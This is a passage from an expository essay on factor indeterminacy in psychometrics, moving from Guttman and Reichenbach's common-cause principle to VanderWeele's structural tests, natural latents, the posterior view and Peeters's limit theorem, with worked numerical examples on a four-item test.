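The regression weights fix Cov(f̂, y) at .575 × .24 + .243 × .18 + .173 × .15 + .123 × .12 ≈ .22. The items predict about 7% of the variance of y, so w has a standard deviation of .97. Cov(u, w) can be anything from −.51 × .97 to +.51 × .97, or about ±.49. The ability's correlation with next year's exam mark can therefore be anywhere from −.27 to .71, depending on which valid factor one takes. It reaches .71 when u is a rescaled copy of w, which makes the part of the exam mark that the test did not predict part of the ability.

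In practice a researcher would probably assume that the exam mark is uncorrelated with the unique factors. Its correlation with the common factor must then be .30, because .24 = .8 × .30, .18 = .6 × .30, and likewise for the other two items. All four items give .30, which is some support for the assumption but does not exclude the other values. Peeters warns that indeterminacy can do harm even when nobody needs factor scores. It also affects structural equation models, which are systems of equations linking common factors to one another and to outside variables.

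### Naming factors from their loadings

Researchers usually name a factor after the tests that load on it. If vocabulary, reading and spelling have high loadings and map reading has none, they call the factor "verbal ability". Guttman objected that loadings cannot establish a factor's identity, because every variable on the cone has the same loadings. At R² = .50, two uncorrelated variables would get the same name from the same loadings. Peeters concludes that the loadings and the correlations among factors do not determine the meaning of any factor whose minimum correlation is below 1.

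Psychologists can reasonably use theory as well as loadings to name a factor. Spelling tests are obviously about language, and a theory of verbal ability would exclude coin tosses and leftover exam marks. This exclusion rests on the theory, which needs support from somewhere other than the factor analysis. Even then, the theory may leave open several psychologically plausible candidates, such as a narrow skill with words and a broader one that includes persistence.

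Elffers, Bethlehem and Gill (1978), in *Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results*, argued that a strong theory of the subject can partly settle the number of factors, the loadings and the unique variances. They still considered the indeterminacy of the factors themselves a major obstacle to interpreting results, and they recommended measuring it with Guttman's minimum correlation. Other psychometricians objected to a measure based on the two most distant candidates. The minimum correlation does leave things out, since two valid factors may correlate highly and still have differently shaped distributions. But a researcher who knows that it is .80 rather than −.50 has learned something useful about how much the factors that fit one name can differ.

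### When a unique variance is zero

The proof above assumed that every unique variance is positive. Psychometricians call it a Heywood case when one of them is zero. Spearman's test of opposites was an example with a single factor, so the test score was the factor. With several factors, a test without a unique part may still leave the factors partly undetermined.

Suppose that some combination of the common factors, a′f, equals a weighted sum of the observed variables, b′x. Substituting x = Λf + e and rearranging gives

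(a − Λ′b)′f = b′e.

The left-hand side contains only common factors and the right-hand side only unique factors, so the two sides are uncorrelated. Since they are also equal, each side is uncorrelated with itself, so it has zero variance and must be zero. The right-hand side is zero only if b gives no weight to tests with unique variance, and the left-hand side is zero only if a = Λ′b, provided that no common factor is a combination of the others. The observed variables therefore determine a combination of factors exactly when its coefficients are a weighted sum of the loadings of tests with no unique variance. Every other combination remains indeterminate, and Guttman's argument still applies to it.

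Consider one such test that draws on two uncorrelated abilities, x = .6f₁ + .8f₂. It reveals this particular mixture perfectly, but a pupil with a high score may owe it to either ability. For any variable t that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with x,

f₁ = .6x + .8t  and  f₂ = .8x − .6t

are valid factors. From this test alone, the determinacy is .36 for f₁ and .64 for f₂, so the minimum correlations are −.28 and .28. Ordinary tests added to the battery would restrict t without fixing it. A second test with no unique part and a different mixture of the two abilities would fix both factors, since a pupil's two scores would then give two equations in two unknowns. In general, m common factors require at least m such tests.

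Factor-analysis programs sometimes estimate a unique variance as zero, or even as negative, which is impossible. This often happens because the sample is small or the model has the wrong number of factors. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a test is free of measurement error, and the determinacy that comes with it may disappear when more pupils take the test.

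## 1956 to 2014: Reichenbach's principle or determinate factors, but not both

Observed variables do not fix their common factors unless they include tests with no unique part. Johnson traces this to the common-cause principle that Reichenbach published in 1956. On Johnson's account, a linear model can have common factors that satisfy the principle or factors that are weighted sums of the observed variables, but not both. If so, indeterminacy follows from requiring a common cause, however well made the tests are.

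### Counting dimensions

A set of variables is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. From k observed variables we can form infinitely many weighted sums, but at most k of them can be linearly independent.

Suppose that a single common factor f were a weighted sum of the k observed variables. Each unique factor is eᵢ = xᵢ − λᵢf, so it would be a weighted sum of them too. That makes k + 1 variables, f and e₁ to eₖ, all built from k. They cannot be linearly independent, so there must be numbers c₀ to cₖ, not all zero, for which

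c₀f + c₁e₁ + … + cₖeₖ = 0.

Taking the covariance of both sides with e₁ eliminates every term except c₁Var(e₁), because the model makes all these variables uncorrelated. The variance is positive, so c₁ = 0. Repeating the step with f and each of the other e's shows that all the numbers are zero, which contradicts the assumption. So f is not a weighted sum of the observed variables. The common factor and the k unique factors need k + 1 independent dimensions, but the observed variables supply only k, and the arbitrary part u supplies the missing one.

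Guttman's theorem relies on very little of Reichenbach's principle. As Johnson points out, it requires the common factors to be uncorrelated with the unique factors, but it lets the unique factors correlate with one another as long as they are linearly independent. Suppose items 3 and 4 of the four-item test use the same diagram, so their unique factors correlate .50. The correlation between the two items rises from .20 to about .60, and f no longer accounts for all of it. The items still fix only 73% of the variance of f, compared with 74% before, so giving up this part of the principle does not make f determinate.

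### Holding the estimate fixed

One might hope to avoid the problem by treating the regression estimate f̂, which testers can calculate, as the factor. Whether it screens off the items is a matter of arithmetic. If items 1 and 2 correlate r₁ and r₂ with some variable, their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains when we hold that variable fixed, is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

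With f held fixed, the top line is .48 − .80 × .60 = 0, as it should be. The estimate has the same covariances with the items as f does, but its standard deviation is only .861. Its correlations with items 1 and 2 are therefore .80/.861 = .929 and .60/.861 = .697, and the partial correlation is

(.48 − .648) / √(.137 × .514) ≈ −.63.

Controlling for the estimate f̂ overcorrects: items that correlated .48 now correlate negatively, and more strongly than before. This happens because f̂ is a weighted total of the four marks. If two pupils have the same total and one did better on item 1, that pupil must have done worse on another item, and item 2 has the next largest weight. Rescaling f̂ to have a variance of 1 doesn't change this, since correlations do not depend on scale.

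Principal component analysis, the best-known alternative to factor analysis, has the same difficulty, because its first component is a weighted sum of the items and the dimension count therefore applies to it too. That component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the items' total variance, about half for these four items.

| Items | Correlation | With f fixed | With f̂ fixed | With the first principal component fixed |
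|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | .48 | 0 | −.63 | −.31 |
| 1 and 3 | .40 | 0 | −.46 | −.34 |
| 1 and 4 | .32 | 0 | −.34 | −.32 |
| 2 and 3 | .30 | 0 | −.18 | −.39 |
| 2 and 4 | .24 | 0 | −.13 | −.34 |
| 3 and 4 | .20 | 0 | −.10 | −.31 |

Using more components does not help. With three of the four components fixed, the items vary along only one dimension, so every pair correlates perfectly, positively or negatively. With all four fixed, the items no longer vary, so their correlations are undefined.

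Oddly, the estimate f̂ predicts the items better than f does, accounting for 86% of the variance in item 1 and 49% in item 2, against 64% and 36% for f. Johnson concludes that factor analysis gives less accurate predictions in exchange for an explanation, and that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould was therefore wrong to call it a "brutally empirical technique". That seems right, although the loss in accuracy is smaller than the percentages suggest, because f̂ is calculated partly from item 1 and so is partly predicting item 1 from itself.

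### When screening off is trivial

The trade-off holds for linear models in which every observed variable has a unique part. If either condition fails, it is easy to have both properties. For instance, let c be a pupil's complete mark sheet, (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). The data determine c completely, and no two items can correlate among pupils with the same mark sheet, because no item varies among them. The mark sheet therefore has both properties, although it did not cause the marks.

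Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, turned this into a theorem about any finite collection of two-valued variables, such as right or wrong answers. They proved that some further variable makes them all independent if and only if the collection has a joint distribution, meaning a single set of probabilities for all the possible combinations of values. If such a variable exists, averaging over its values gives the joint distribution. To prove the converse, they gave each combination its own number, which serves as the variable's value. Four right-or-wrong items have 16 combinations, so the "common cause" takes 16 values, and its value determines every answer. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, stated the result for variables with more than two values.

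The theorem does rule out a common cause for some sets of correlations. An example is three variables that each equal 1 or −1 equally often, with a correlation of −1 between every pair. If X is always the opposite of Y, and Y is always the opposite of Z, then X and Z must be equal, so their correlation cannot be −1. No joint distribution has these correlations, so no common cause could produce them. Suppes and Zanotti had quantum physics in mind, where certain sets of measurement results have no joint distribution. Test scores always have one, because every pupil answers every item, and the table of how many pupils gave each combination of answers is itself a joint distribution.

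For test scores, then, a variable that screens them off from one another always exists, so its existence is no evidence of a real cause. Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the "artificial character" of their variable severely limits its scientific interest. In Reichenbach's theatre example, a label that sorts nights into "both ill", "only he ill", "only she ill" and "neither ill" screens off the two illnesses from each other just as well as the tainted food does. A variable that is not artificial in this way may still not be a common cause. Van Bork and colleagues note that if A causes B and B causes C, holding B fixed makes A and C independent, just as it would if B caused both.

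Spearman's model has empirical content because it requires *one* quantity, acting linearly, to account for all the correlations. Data can fail to meet this requirement, as the marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation did. Screening off is better treated as a condition we may impose on a proposed common cause than as a way of recognising one.

### Is the undetermined part real?

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when a rival theory fits the evidence equally well. Johnson presents factor indeterminacy as an unusually exact case, because we can write down the rivals and measure how much they differ.

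The philosopher of science John Norton argued in 2008 that such rivalries are usually less serious than they look. If two theories can be proved to have the same observable consequences, he argued, they probably share a core that yields all of those consequences, and whatever else they contain represents nothing physical. One of his examples is Hendrik Lorentz's ether, a medium that was supposed to fill space and be truly at rest. Any steady motion could equally well have been called the state of rest, and no observation favoured one choice over another. Physicists came to treat the state of rest as a fiction rather than an unknowable fact.

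The arbitrary part of a factor looks similar. Every version of the factor shares f̂, and the items provide no evidence for one choice of u over another. On Norton's view, we should perhaps keep f̂ and drop u.

Johnson agrees that the description fits but denies that the conclusion follows. Physicists could drop the state of rest and keep everything else in the theory. If we drop u, the remaining f̂ does not screen off the items, so at least one claim of the factor model becomes false. Different choices of u also have different consequences for the ability itself, as with the coin and the die. Finally, two valid factors can be uncorrelated, so the rivals need not resemble one another in the way Norton expected of theories that we can prove equivalent.

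This is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep the common cause and discard u, but a weaker one to someone who gives up both. The loadings and unique variances reproduce all six correlations without any pupil having a factor score, and a researcher who wants only a compact summary of the correlations can stop there. There may also be no theory that keeps what the rivals share and removes the surplus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* say that nothing guarantees such a reformulation in a similar case in Newtonian physics. So the case for u is only as strong as the case for a common cause, which needs evidence beyond the correlations among the items.

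### Testing whether a factor acts as one cause

Some of that evidence can come from variables outside the test. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, distinguish a basic factor model from a structural one. In the basic model, the equations xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ fit the items. The structural model adds that the items have no effects of their own and that anything that affects them does so through f. Researchers who find that one factor fits a questionnaire often use the total score as if the structural model were true.

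The structural model has a consequence that we can check without observing f. Let Z be any other variable, such as whether a pupil took a course. If Z is related to the items only through f, then the average of item i in any group is λᵢ times the average of f in that group. So for two groups,

(difference in average xᵢ) / λᵢ

must be the same for every item. A course that raises the ability itself by half a standard deviation should raise the four items by .40, .30, .25 and .20. A course that drills pupils in item 1, and raises only that item, violates the condition, even if one factor fitted the scores perfectly before the course began. Z need not be a cause or an effect of f. The condition must also hold when some third variable produces the association between Z and f, so researchers don't have to adjust for such variables first.

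VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied this test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used five-item questionnaire that one factor fits well. In an earlier study of older Americans, people in the top third of total scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as people in the bottom third. Four of the items, taken separately, had ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98, or practically no association. With data on 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural model. If that model were true, a mismatch this large would arise by chance about once in 90 billion samples.

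This test uses estimates of the loadings, which could be wrong if the unique factors correlate. A second version avoids these estimates by comparing more than two groups. If the model holds, the pattern of differences across items must be the same for every pair of groups, up to a multiplier. This version also rejected the model when applied to four groups based on survival and earlier exercise habits.

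Factor indeterminacy does not weaken the result. If even one valid factor left Z uncorrelated with all the unique factors, the covariances of Z with the items would be proportional to the loadings. When they are not proportional, every variable on the cone fails. Rejection does not show which model is right, since the items might have effects of their own, or several unobserved variables might underlie them. The scale can still be a useful summary of how satisfied people are. Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because the next outcome or treatment might fail, although VanderWeele and Vansteelandt allow that many passes would give some reason to believe in a single cause.

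### Two causes that look like one, and one that looks like two

A model can also fit well with the wrong number of causes. VanderWeele and Batty (2023), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, consider two distinct factors that influence each other over time, as anxiety and depression probably do. In their simulations, each factor's next value was .8 times its present value plus γ times the other factor's present value, plus a random disturbance.

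With γ = .35, each step multiplies the sum of the two factors by .8 + .35 = 1.15 and their difference by .8 − .35 = .45. The difference soon becomes negligible beside the sum, so the two factors become nearly proportional. If they start out uncorrelated and we ignore the disturbances, their correlation is .73 after one step, .95 after two and .99 after three.

VanderWeele and Batty simulated 1,000 people with six items, three for each factor, and let the disturbances shrink by a tenth at every step. A standard test strongly rejected a one-factor model at the start and still rejected it after three steps (p = .004), but no longer rejected it after five (p = .57). Across a range of other settings, the second factor became undetectable after 2 to 10 steps on average. VanderWeele and Batty also proved that two factors remain distinguishable in the long run only if neither affects the other. The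 proof assumes that influences are linear, that the item scores settle into a stable distribution, and that the disturbances die away fast enough.

The assumption about disturbances matters a good deal because anxiety and depression will not converge if people keep experiencing shocks that cause one but not the other. VanderWeele and Batty suggest that their assumption is reasonable where people change most when they are young and settle down by mid-life. Their conclusion bears on earlier studies in which researchers found that one factor fitted scales for anxiety and depression, and inferred that the scales measure only general distress. Long-term studies indicate that each condition makes the other more likely later, so we might expect to find one factor even if the conditions are distinct. Scores from a single occasion cannot distinguish between these explanations.

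Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer two variables where there is only one. VanderWeele, in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, simulated six items that all depended strongly on one variable. Three of them did not register differences among people in roughly the lower half of the range, and the other three did not register differences in the upper half. A one-factor model did not fit the data, but a two-factor model fitted very well. Questionnaires that mix positively and negatively worded items may behave like this. For example, strongly denying that things always go wrong does not show how optimistic a person is. The common finding that optimism and pessimism are separate factors may therefore be partly due to the wording.

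### Natural latents

Johnson's trade-off concerns exact requirements. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider related requirements that a variable can satisfy approximately. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different unobserved variables, and ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses. They hope to clarify factor models in psychology, among other cases.

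Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, each of which may contain many measurements. A variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we hold the variable fixed, which is screening off in its full form;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines the variable, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being a determinate factor that also satisfies Reichenbach's principle. We can determine it from either half of the container, and once we know it, the detailed motions of the molecules in one half are practically independent of those in the other.

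Exact natural latents are unique. Suppose L meets the redundancy condition, so that L = g(X₁) = h(X₂) for some functions g and h, and let M be any variable that meets the mediation condition. Once M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so g(X₁) and h(X₂) are too. Both equal L, so L is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. L is therefore a function of M. If L and M are both natural latents, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how their values are labeled.

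Alice therefore has her guarantee if her variable is a natural latent and Bob's meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this, using the kind of trivial common cause that limits the theorem of Suppes and Zanotti. When X₁ is held fixed, it is constant and so independent of X₂, and the same holds with the two swapped. Bob could therefore choose either X₁ or X₂ as his unobserved variable. Since Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what the redundancy condition requires.

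This does not overturn the trade-off. If a single linear factor were an exact natural latent over the separate items, each item alone would determine it, and no item would have a unique part. Exact natural latents over any two parts are rare in any case, because they require some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂. If item scores are jointly normal and every item has a unique part, every combination of scores is possible, so only constant functions meet this requirement, and a constant does not screen off anything.

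The approximate version is more useful. Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from the two conditions in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, then the uncertainty left about L given M is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0. The second batch predicts whether the first came out mostly heads to within .058 bits on average. By the theorem, the bias must then predict whether the first came out mostly heads to within about .12 bits.

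Johnson's four items fall far short of this. Items 1 and 2 alone predict 70% of the variance of f, but items 3 and 4 alone predict only 34%. A test would have to be much more informative before either half could replace the whole. If each half predicted 95% of the factor's variance, the minimum correlation between valid factors would be at least .90, so approximate redundancy goes together with a narrow cone.

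The guarantee also depends on how we divide the observations. Suppose two separate containers of gas have unrelated temperatures. If X₁ consists of the left half of each container and X₂ of the right halves, the pair of temperatures is approximately a natural latent. If X₁ is one container and X₂ is the other, the two parts are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice's and Bob's variables match only if they divide the observations in the same way.

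## 1971 to 2026: One unknown factor or infinitely many, and whether more variables settle it

Psychologists paid little attention to Guttman's result during the 1960s. According to Peeters, interest revived when Peter Schönemann took it up in 1971. Schönemann and Wang (1972) derived limits on how closely valid sets of factors must agree and applied them to empirical examples in *Some new results on factor indeterminacy*. Researchers then disagreed about whether a factor model describes one unknown variable or infinitely many, and about whether adding tests would make the difference unimportant.

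### A fixed total of indeterminacy

Guttman's minimum correlation concerns one common factor at a time. Schönemann looked at whole sets of factors, common and unique together. Take two valid sets, correlate each factor in one with its counterpart in the other, and average the correlations. As Ward, in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, explains, the lowest possible average for p observed variables and m uncorrelated common factors is

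(p − m) / (p + m).

The loadings do not appear in this formula, so it gives (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = .60 for the four-item test and for any other four-item test with a single factor, however good or bad the items.

To see why, consider how much of each factor's variance the items leave undetermined. For f the share is 1 − R². Valid versions of a unique factor have the form eᵢ = êᵢ − λᵢu, so the undetermined part of eᵢ has variance λᵢ²(1 − R²), out of a total of 1 − λᵢ². Adding up the shares for f and all the e's gives

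(1 − R²) + (1 − R²) Σ λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²) = (1 − R²)(1 + S) = 1.

The undetermined shares therefore always add up to one whole factor. In the four-item test they fall as follows:

| Factor | Undetermined share | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|
| f | .26 | .48 |
| e₁ | .46 | .08 |
| e₂ | .15 | .71 |
| e₃ | .09 | .83 |
| e₄ | .05 | .90 |
| Average | .20 | .60 |

The worst-determined factor is the unique factor of item 1, the best item. Most of that item's variance comes from the common factor f, so a modest uncertainty about f is large relative to the variance left for the unique factor. Better items shift indeterminacy from the common factor to the unique factors, and a longer test spreads the same total indeterminacy over more unique factors.

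For this reason the average is a poor guide to the common factor, and Ward concentrates on the common factor's own minimum correlation. Ward also relates this minimum to reliability, which testers routinely report. If all the items have equal loadings, the reliability of the total score equals R². A test with a reliability of .80 therefore has a minimum correlation of .60, and one with a reliability of .50 has a minimum correlation of 0. Two equally loaded measures that correlate 1/3 with each other give a total score with a reliability of .50, so their minimum correlation is also 0.

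Ward recommends at least six to eight items for a scale. This is a fairly weak requirement, since eight items with loadings of .5 give a factor a minimum correlation of only .45. Ward's warning against extracting too many factors to improve the fit is more useful. Twelve tests that all load .5 on one factor give it a minimum correlation of .60. If twelve such tests are split among four uncorrelated factors, three to each, every factor's minimum correlation is 0.

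### The posterior distribution of a factor score

These calculations treat every variable that meets the model's conditions as a factor. Guttman and Schönemann took this view, which implies that a model that fits has infinitely many factors. McDonald (1974) rejected it in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*. In his view, a factor is unobservable and "uniquely defined but numerically indeterminate", meaning that there is one factor but we cannot calculate its values.

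David Bartholomew, a statistician, developed a similar view in 1981. According to Peeters, Bartholomew thought that many psychometricians had mistaken the factor for an unknown parameter when it is a random variable. A random variable's posterior distribution describes what we know about it after seeing data, and indeterminacy means only that this distribution has some spread.

For one factor we can work out the posterior directly. Suppose that f and the unique factors are independent and normally distributed. Before the test, f has mean 0 and variance 1. For a pupil with a given f, item i has mean λᵢf and variance 1 − λᵢ². Bayes's rule multiplies the corresponding densities:

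p(f | x) ∝ exp{ −f²/2 − Σ (xᵢ − λᵢf)² / [2(1 − λᵢ²)] }.

Collecting the terms that contain f leaves

−(1 + S)f²/2 + f Σ λᵢxᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²)

in the exponent. This is a normal distribution with

mean = Σ λᵢxᵢ / [(1 − λᵢ²)(1 + S)] = f̂,

variance = 1 / (1 + S) = 1 − R².

With one factor, the posterior mean is the regression estimate, and the posterior variance is 1 − R², the same as the variance of the arbitrary part u in Guttman's theorem. With several factors, the posterior means are ΦΛ′Σ⁻¹x and the posterior covariance matrix is (Φ⁻¹ + Λ′Ψ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹, which is also the covariance matrix of u.

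For the pupil who scored 1 on all four items, the posterior has mean 1.11 and standard deviation .51. A tester who accepts the normal model would say that this pupil's ability lies between .12 and 2.11 with 95% probability. The interval is equally wide for every pupil because the posterior variance does not depend on the scores.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides use 1 − R², but they disagree about which number to report. McDonald considered Guttman's minimum correlation inconsistent with the factor model's foundations in probability theory, and wanted to return to older measures based on how well the tests predict the factor. For the four-item test, f correlates .86 with its estimate, which sounds much better than a minimum correlation of .48.

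The posterior helps to explain the gap. If we draw a value of f for each pupil from the posterior, and then draw again independently, the two lists of factor scores correlate R², or .74. The correlation falls to .48 only if the second list mirrors the first, with each pupil's second value as far from the estimate as the first but on the opposite side. There is little reason to worry about this mirror image if each pupil has one true but unknown score, but if anything that satisfies the equations is a factor, the second list is as much a factor as the first.

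The choice of measure depends on what makes something a factor. Maraun (1996), in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, argued that the model's equations alone determine what counts as a common factor. On his account, there are infinitely many common factors because infinitely many variables satisfy the equations, and the posterior view confuses this criterion with ideas about hidden causes that come from outside the model. Similarly, the equation x² = 4 has two solutions, and it would be a mistake to say that x is a single number which is 2 with probability one half. That kind of description does suit a die under a cup, which has landed on one face that we can't see. Maraun's paper opened a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*, in which the invited commentators disagreed sharply.

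McDonald's phrase "uniquely defined" is right if we identify a factor by its distribution. Under the normal model, every valid factor that is jointly normal with the items has the same joint distribution with them, so the mean, the variance, and each pupil's posterior are the same whichever factor we choose. The candidates differ only in which pupils get which values, just as a fair coin toss and its opposite have the same distribution but disagree every time. If we instead identify a factor by its values for particular pupils, there are infinitely many.

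Testers usually want values for particular pupils, and they often want to relate those values to something outside the test. The posterior given the four items does not determine that relation without a further assumption. In the earlier example of next year's exam mark, a Bayesian can narrow the possible correlations to .30 by assuming that the mark is independent of the item scores once f is fixed, but this assumption does not follow from the posterior.

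Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should quantify the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem. One of Peeters's reasons is that the estimates f̂ and ê do not satisfy the model. That is a good objection to treating the estimate as the factor, though Bartholomew's answer was the whole posterior distribution. If we draw one value per pupil from the posterior, we get a variable with variance 1 that is a valid factor. But a second round of draws gives another valid factor, and on the posterior view at most one of them can be the pupils' actual ability.

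The posterior view therefore suits a researcher who has independent grounds for thinking that a particular ability exists and fits the model, because the margin of error then refers to that ability. If the only description of the ability is "whatever satisfies these equations", as it nearly was for Spearman, Maraun's position is hard to avoid.

### Indeterminacy as uncertainty in measurement

Rigdon, Becker and Sarstedt (2019), in *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty*, argue that factor indeterminacy is uncertainty in the sense used in metrology, the science of measurement in physics and engineering. Metrologists attach a statement of uncertainty to every measurement. This uncertainty includes random error but is broader, and it is distinct from systematic error. Rigdon and colleagues say that psychologists mostly leave it out of their reports.

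Their main worry is about validity. A researcher begins with a concept, such as the ability to rotate objects, and uses a common factor to represent it. Indeterminacy blurs the link between the two. Suppose that the true ability correlates .80 with the regression estimate from the four-item test, and that the items hold no further information about it. Its correlation with the common factor is then

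.80 × .861 ± √(1 − .80²) × .509 = .69 ± .31,

which is anything from .38 to .99. At the upper end the factor is practically the ability. At the lower end the ability accounts for about 15% of the factor's variance, and the loadings and model fit are the same in both cases.

This proposal lets researchers report the problem without first agreeing on how many factors there are. Unlike McDonald, who concluded that the older measures have no disturbing consequences for the model, Rigdon, Becker and Sarstedt regard indeterminacy as a fundamental threat to psychological measurement. They want researchers to quantify it so that they can reduce it over time.

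### How many variables it takes

The most obvious way to reduce indeterminacy is to add tests, as Spearman suggested. If p tests each load .5 on the factor, each contributes .25/.75 = 1/3 to S, so S = p/3 and the undetermined share of the factor is 1 − R² = 3/(p + 3).

| Tests | S | Determinacy R² | Minimum correlation | 95% margin for one pupil | Pairs of pupils ranked in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
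| 3 | 1 | .50 | 0 | ±1.39 | 50% |
| 27 | 9 | .90 | .80 | ±.62 | 20% |
| 57 | 19 | .95 | .90 | ±.44 | 14% |
| 297 | 99 | .99 | .98 | ±.20 | 6% |

The fifth column gives the posterior margin of error, and the last column compares the two most different valid factors. Both assume normal distributions. The two measures improve together, so more tests help whichever view of factors one takes.

Adding tests helps most at first. Twenty-four extra tests raise the minimum correlation from 0 to .80, but going from .90 to .98 takes another 240. The number needed also depends heavily on the loadings: a determinacy of .99 requires 56 tests with loadings of .8, or 1,001 tests with loadings of .3. High loadings are hard to obtain legitimately, because the easiest way to make tests correlate strongly is to make them nearly identical, and nearly identical tests tend to share specific skills, which violates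 the one-factor model.

Long batteries also reduce the conflict Johnson found between determinate factors and Reichenbach's principle. When the regression estimate is held fixed, any two of the three tests correlate −.50. With 297 tests the correlation is −.003, so the estimate almost screens the tests off from one another. The conflict never fully disappears in a finite battery, but few researchers would notice it at this size.

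### Whether different tests lead to the same factor

All this assumes that the new tests measure the same factor as the old ones. Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, showed that the original tests do not determine which factor that is. An infinite series of added tests can fit a single-factor model together with the original tests and uniquely determine the factor of the whole series. A different infinite series can do the same but determine a different factor, and both factors are valid for the original tests.

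Guttman's theorem makes it easy to construct an example. Suppose that sense of direction and skill at drawing are both uncorrelated with the four item scores and with each other. Scale each to have variance .259, call them u and v, and let

f = f̂ + u  and  f* = f̂ + v.

Both f and f* are valid factors of the four-item test. They share only f̂, so they correlate .74. One research group writes new tests, perhaps about finding one's way through buildings, that each have the form .5f plus an independent unique factor. Another group writes tests, perhaps about sketching objects from other angles, that each have the form .5f* plus an independent unique factor.

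Each group finds that a single factor fits its new tests and the original four. In both groups the new tests correlate .25 with one another and .40 with item 1. As the batteries grow, the first group measures f more and more precisely and the second does the same for f*, so each can report a determinacy close to 1. Neither group could tell from its own data that they have measured different abilities.

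They would find out by combining the batteries. A test from the first group would correlate .5 × .5 × .74 ≈ .19 with a test from the second, but a single factor would require a correlation of .25. If f* had been the mirror image of f, the correlation would have been .12. The combined battery needs two factors, and the four original items do not determine which of the two they were measuring.

In the same year, J. S. Williams proposed eliminating the indeterminacy by redefining the factor model. One definition that would do this includes the infinite collection of tests. If a researcher specifies the whole collection in advance and is right that one factor fits it, that factor is unique. Mulaik and McDonald accept that the factor of an infinite collection is unique. But a researcher with four items has not specified such a collection, and the items are compatible with many such collections.

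Mulaik later suggested working towards the larger collection through a sequence of studies, each adding tests and checking whether the earlier factor persists. Steiger objected that if the factor persists, some indeterminacy remains, and the usual formula gives its size for the largest battery. If the factor does not persist, the researcher can say that the new tests came from the wrong domain or that the new pupils differed from the old ones.

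Steiger is right about the remaining indeterminacy. The sequence of studies can still provide evidence if researchers decide beforehand which tests belong to the domain and keep those that fail. The theory that finding one's way and sketching use the same ability predicts a correlation of .25 between the two sorts of test, so the observed .19 would count against it. A researcher who then drops one sort of test keeps the single factor by redefining the ability.

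### Peeters's limit theorem

Peeters generalised the argument for many variables in 2026. Guttman had already proved a version of it, and Peeters extends that version to any identified arrangement of factors, correlated or not. The theorem describes a sequence of ever larger sets of variables to which the same kind of model applies. Its main conditions are these:

- the number of common factors m stays finite;
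- each factor influences a fixed share of the variables, so the number of variables that load on it grows in proportion to p;
- the loadings that are not zero do not fade away, which means that each one, divided by the standard deviation of the unique factor, stays above some positive number φ in size.

If the unique factors may correlate, a further condition excludes exact cancellations among these scaled loadings. The theorem then states that

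(Φ⁻¹ + Λ′Ψ⁻¹Λ)⁻¹ → 0  as p grows without limit.

This is the covariance matrix of u, so the arbitrary part vanishes. The regression estimate converges to the factor, the minimum correlation rises to 1, and the posterior concentrates on a single value. Most of these results do not require normal distributions.

To prove this for one factor, suppose a share c of the variables load on it. Then S is at least cpφ², so 1 − R² is at most 1/(1 + cpφ²), which goes to zero as p grows. Without the condition on fading loadings, the result can fail. Suppose test j has a loading of 1/√(1 + j²), so that the loadings are .71, .45, .32, .24 and so on. The tests then add 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on to S, which never exceeds 1.645. The first four tests give a determinacy of .59, and infinitely many more would raise it only to .62.

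With several factors, the listed conditions are not quite enough. Peeters's proof assumes that the columns of loadings for different factors become nearly perpendicular when p is large, which the conditions do not guarantee. Suppose that verbal and spatial ability are uncorrelated, that three tests load .5 on verbal ability alone, and that every other test loads .5 on both abilities. The loadings do not shrink as tests are added, and both abilities influence almost all the tests. Adding more of the mixed tests determines the sum of the two abilities more and more precisely, but only the three verbal tests help separate them. The determinacy of each ability therefore approaches only .67, and its minimum correlation only .33. The theorem also needs the number of tests that help separate the factors to keep growing. This happens automatically when each test loads on a single factor.

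Peeters also proposes a check that researchers can make on real data. As p grows, the other variables together come closer to determining the factors, so any two variables should become almost uncorrelated when all the rest are held fixed. With one factor and equal loadings of .5, this correlation is 1/(p + 2), or .20 for three variables and .003 for 297. Small values are necessary for a well-determined factor model but not sufficient, since variables with no common factor would also produce them.

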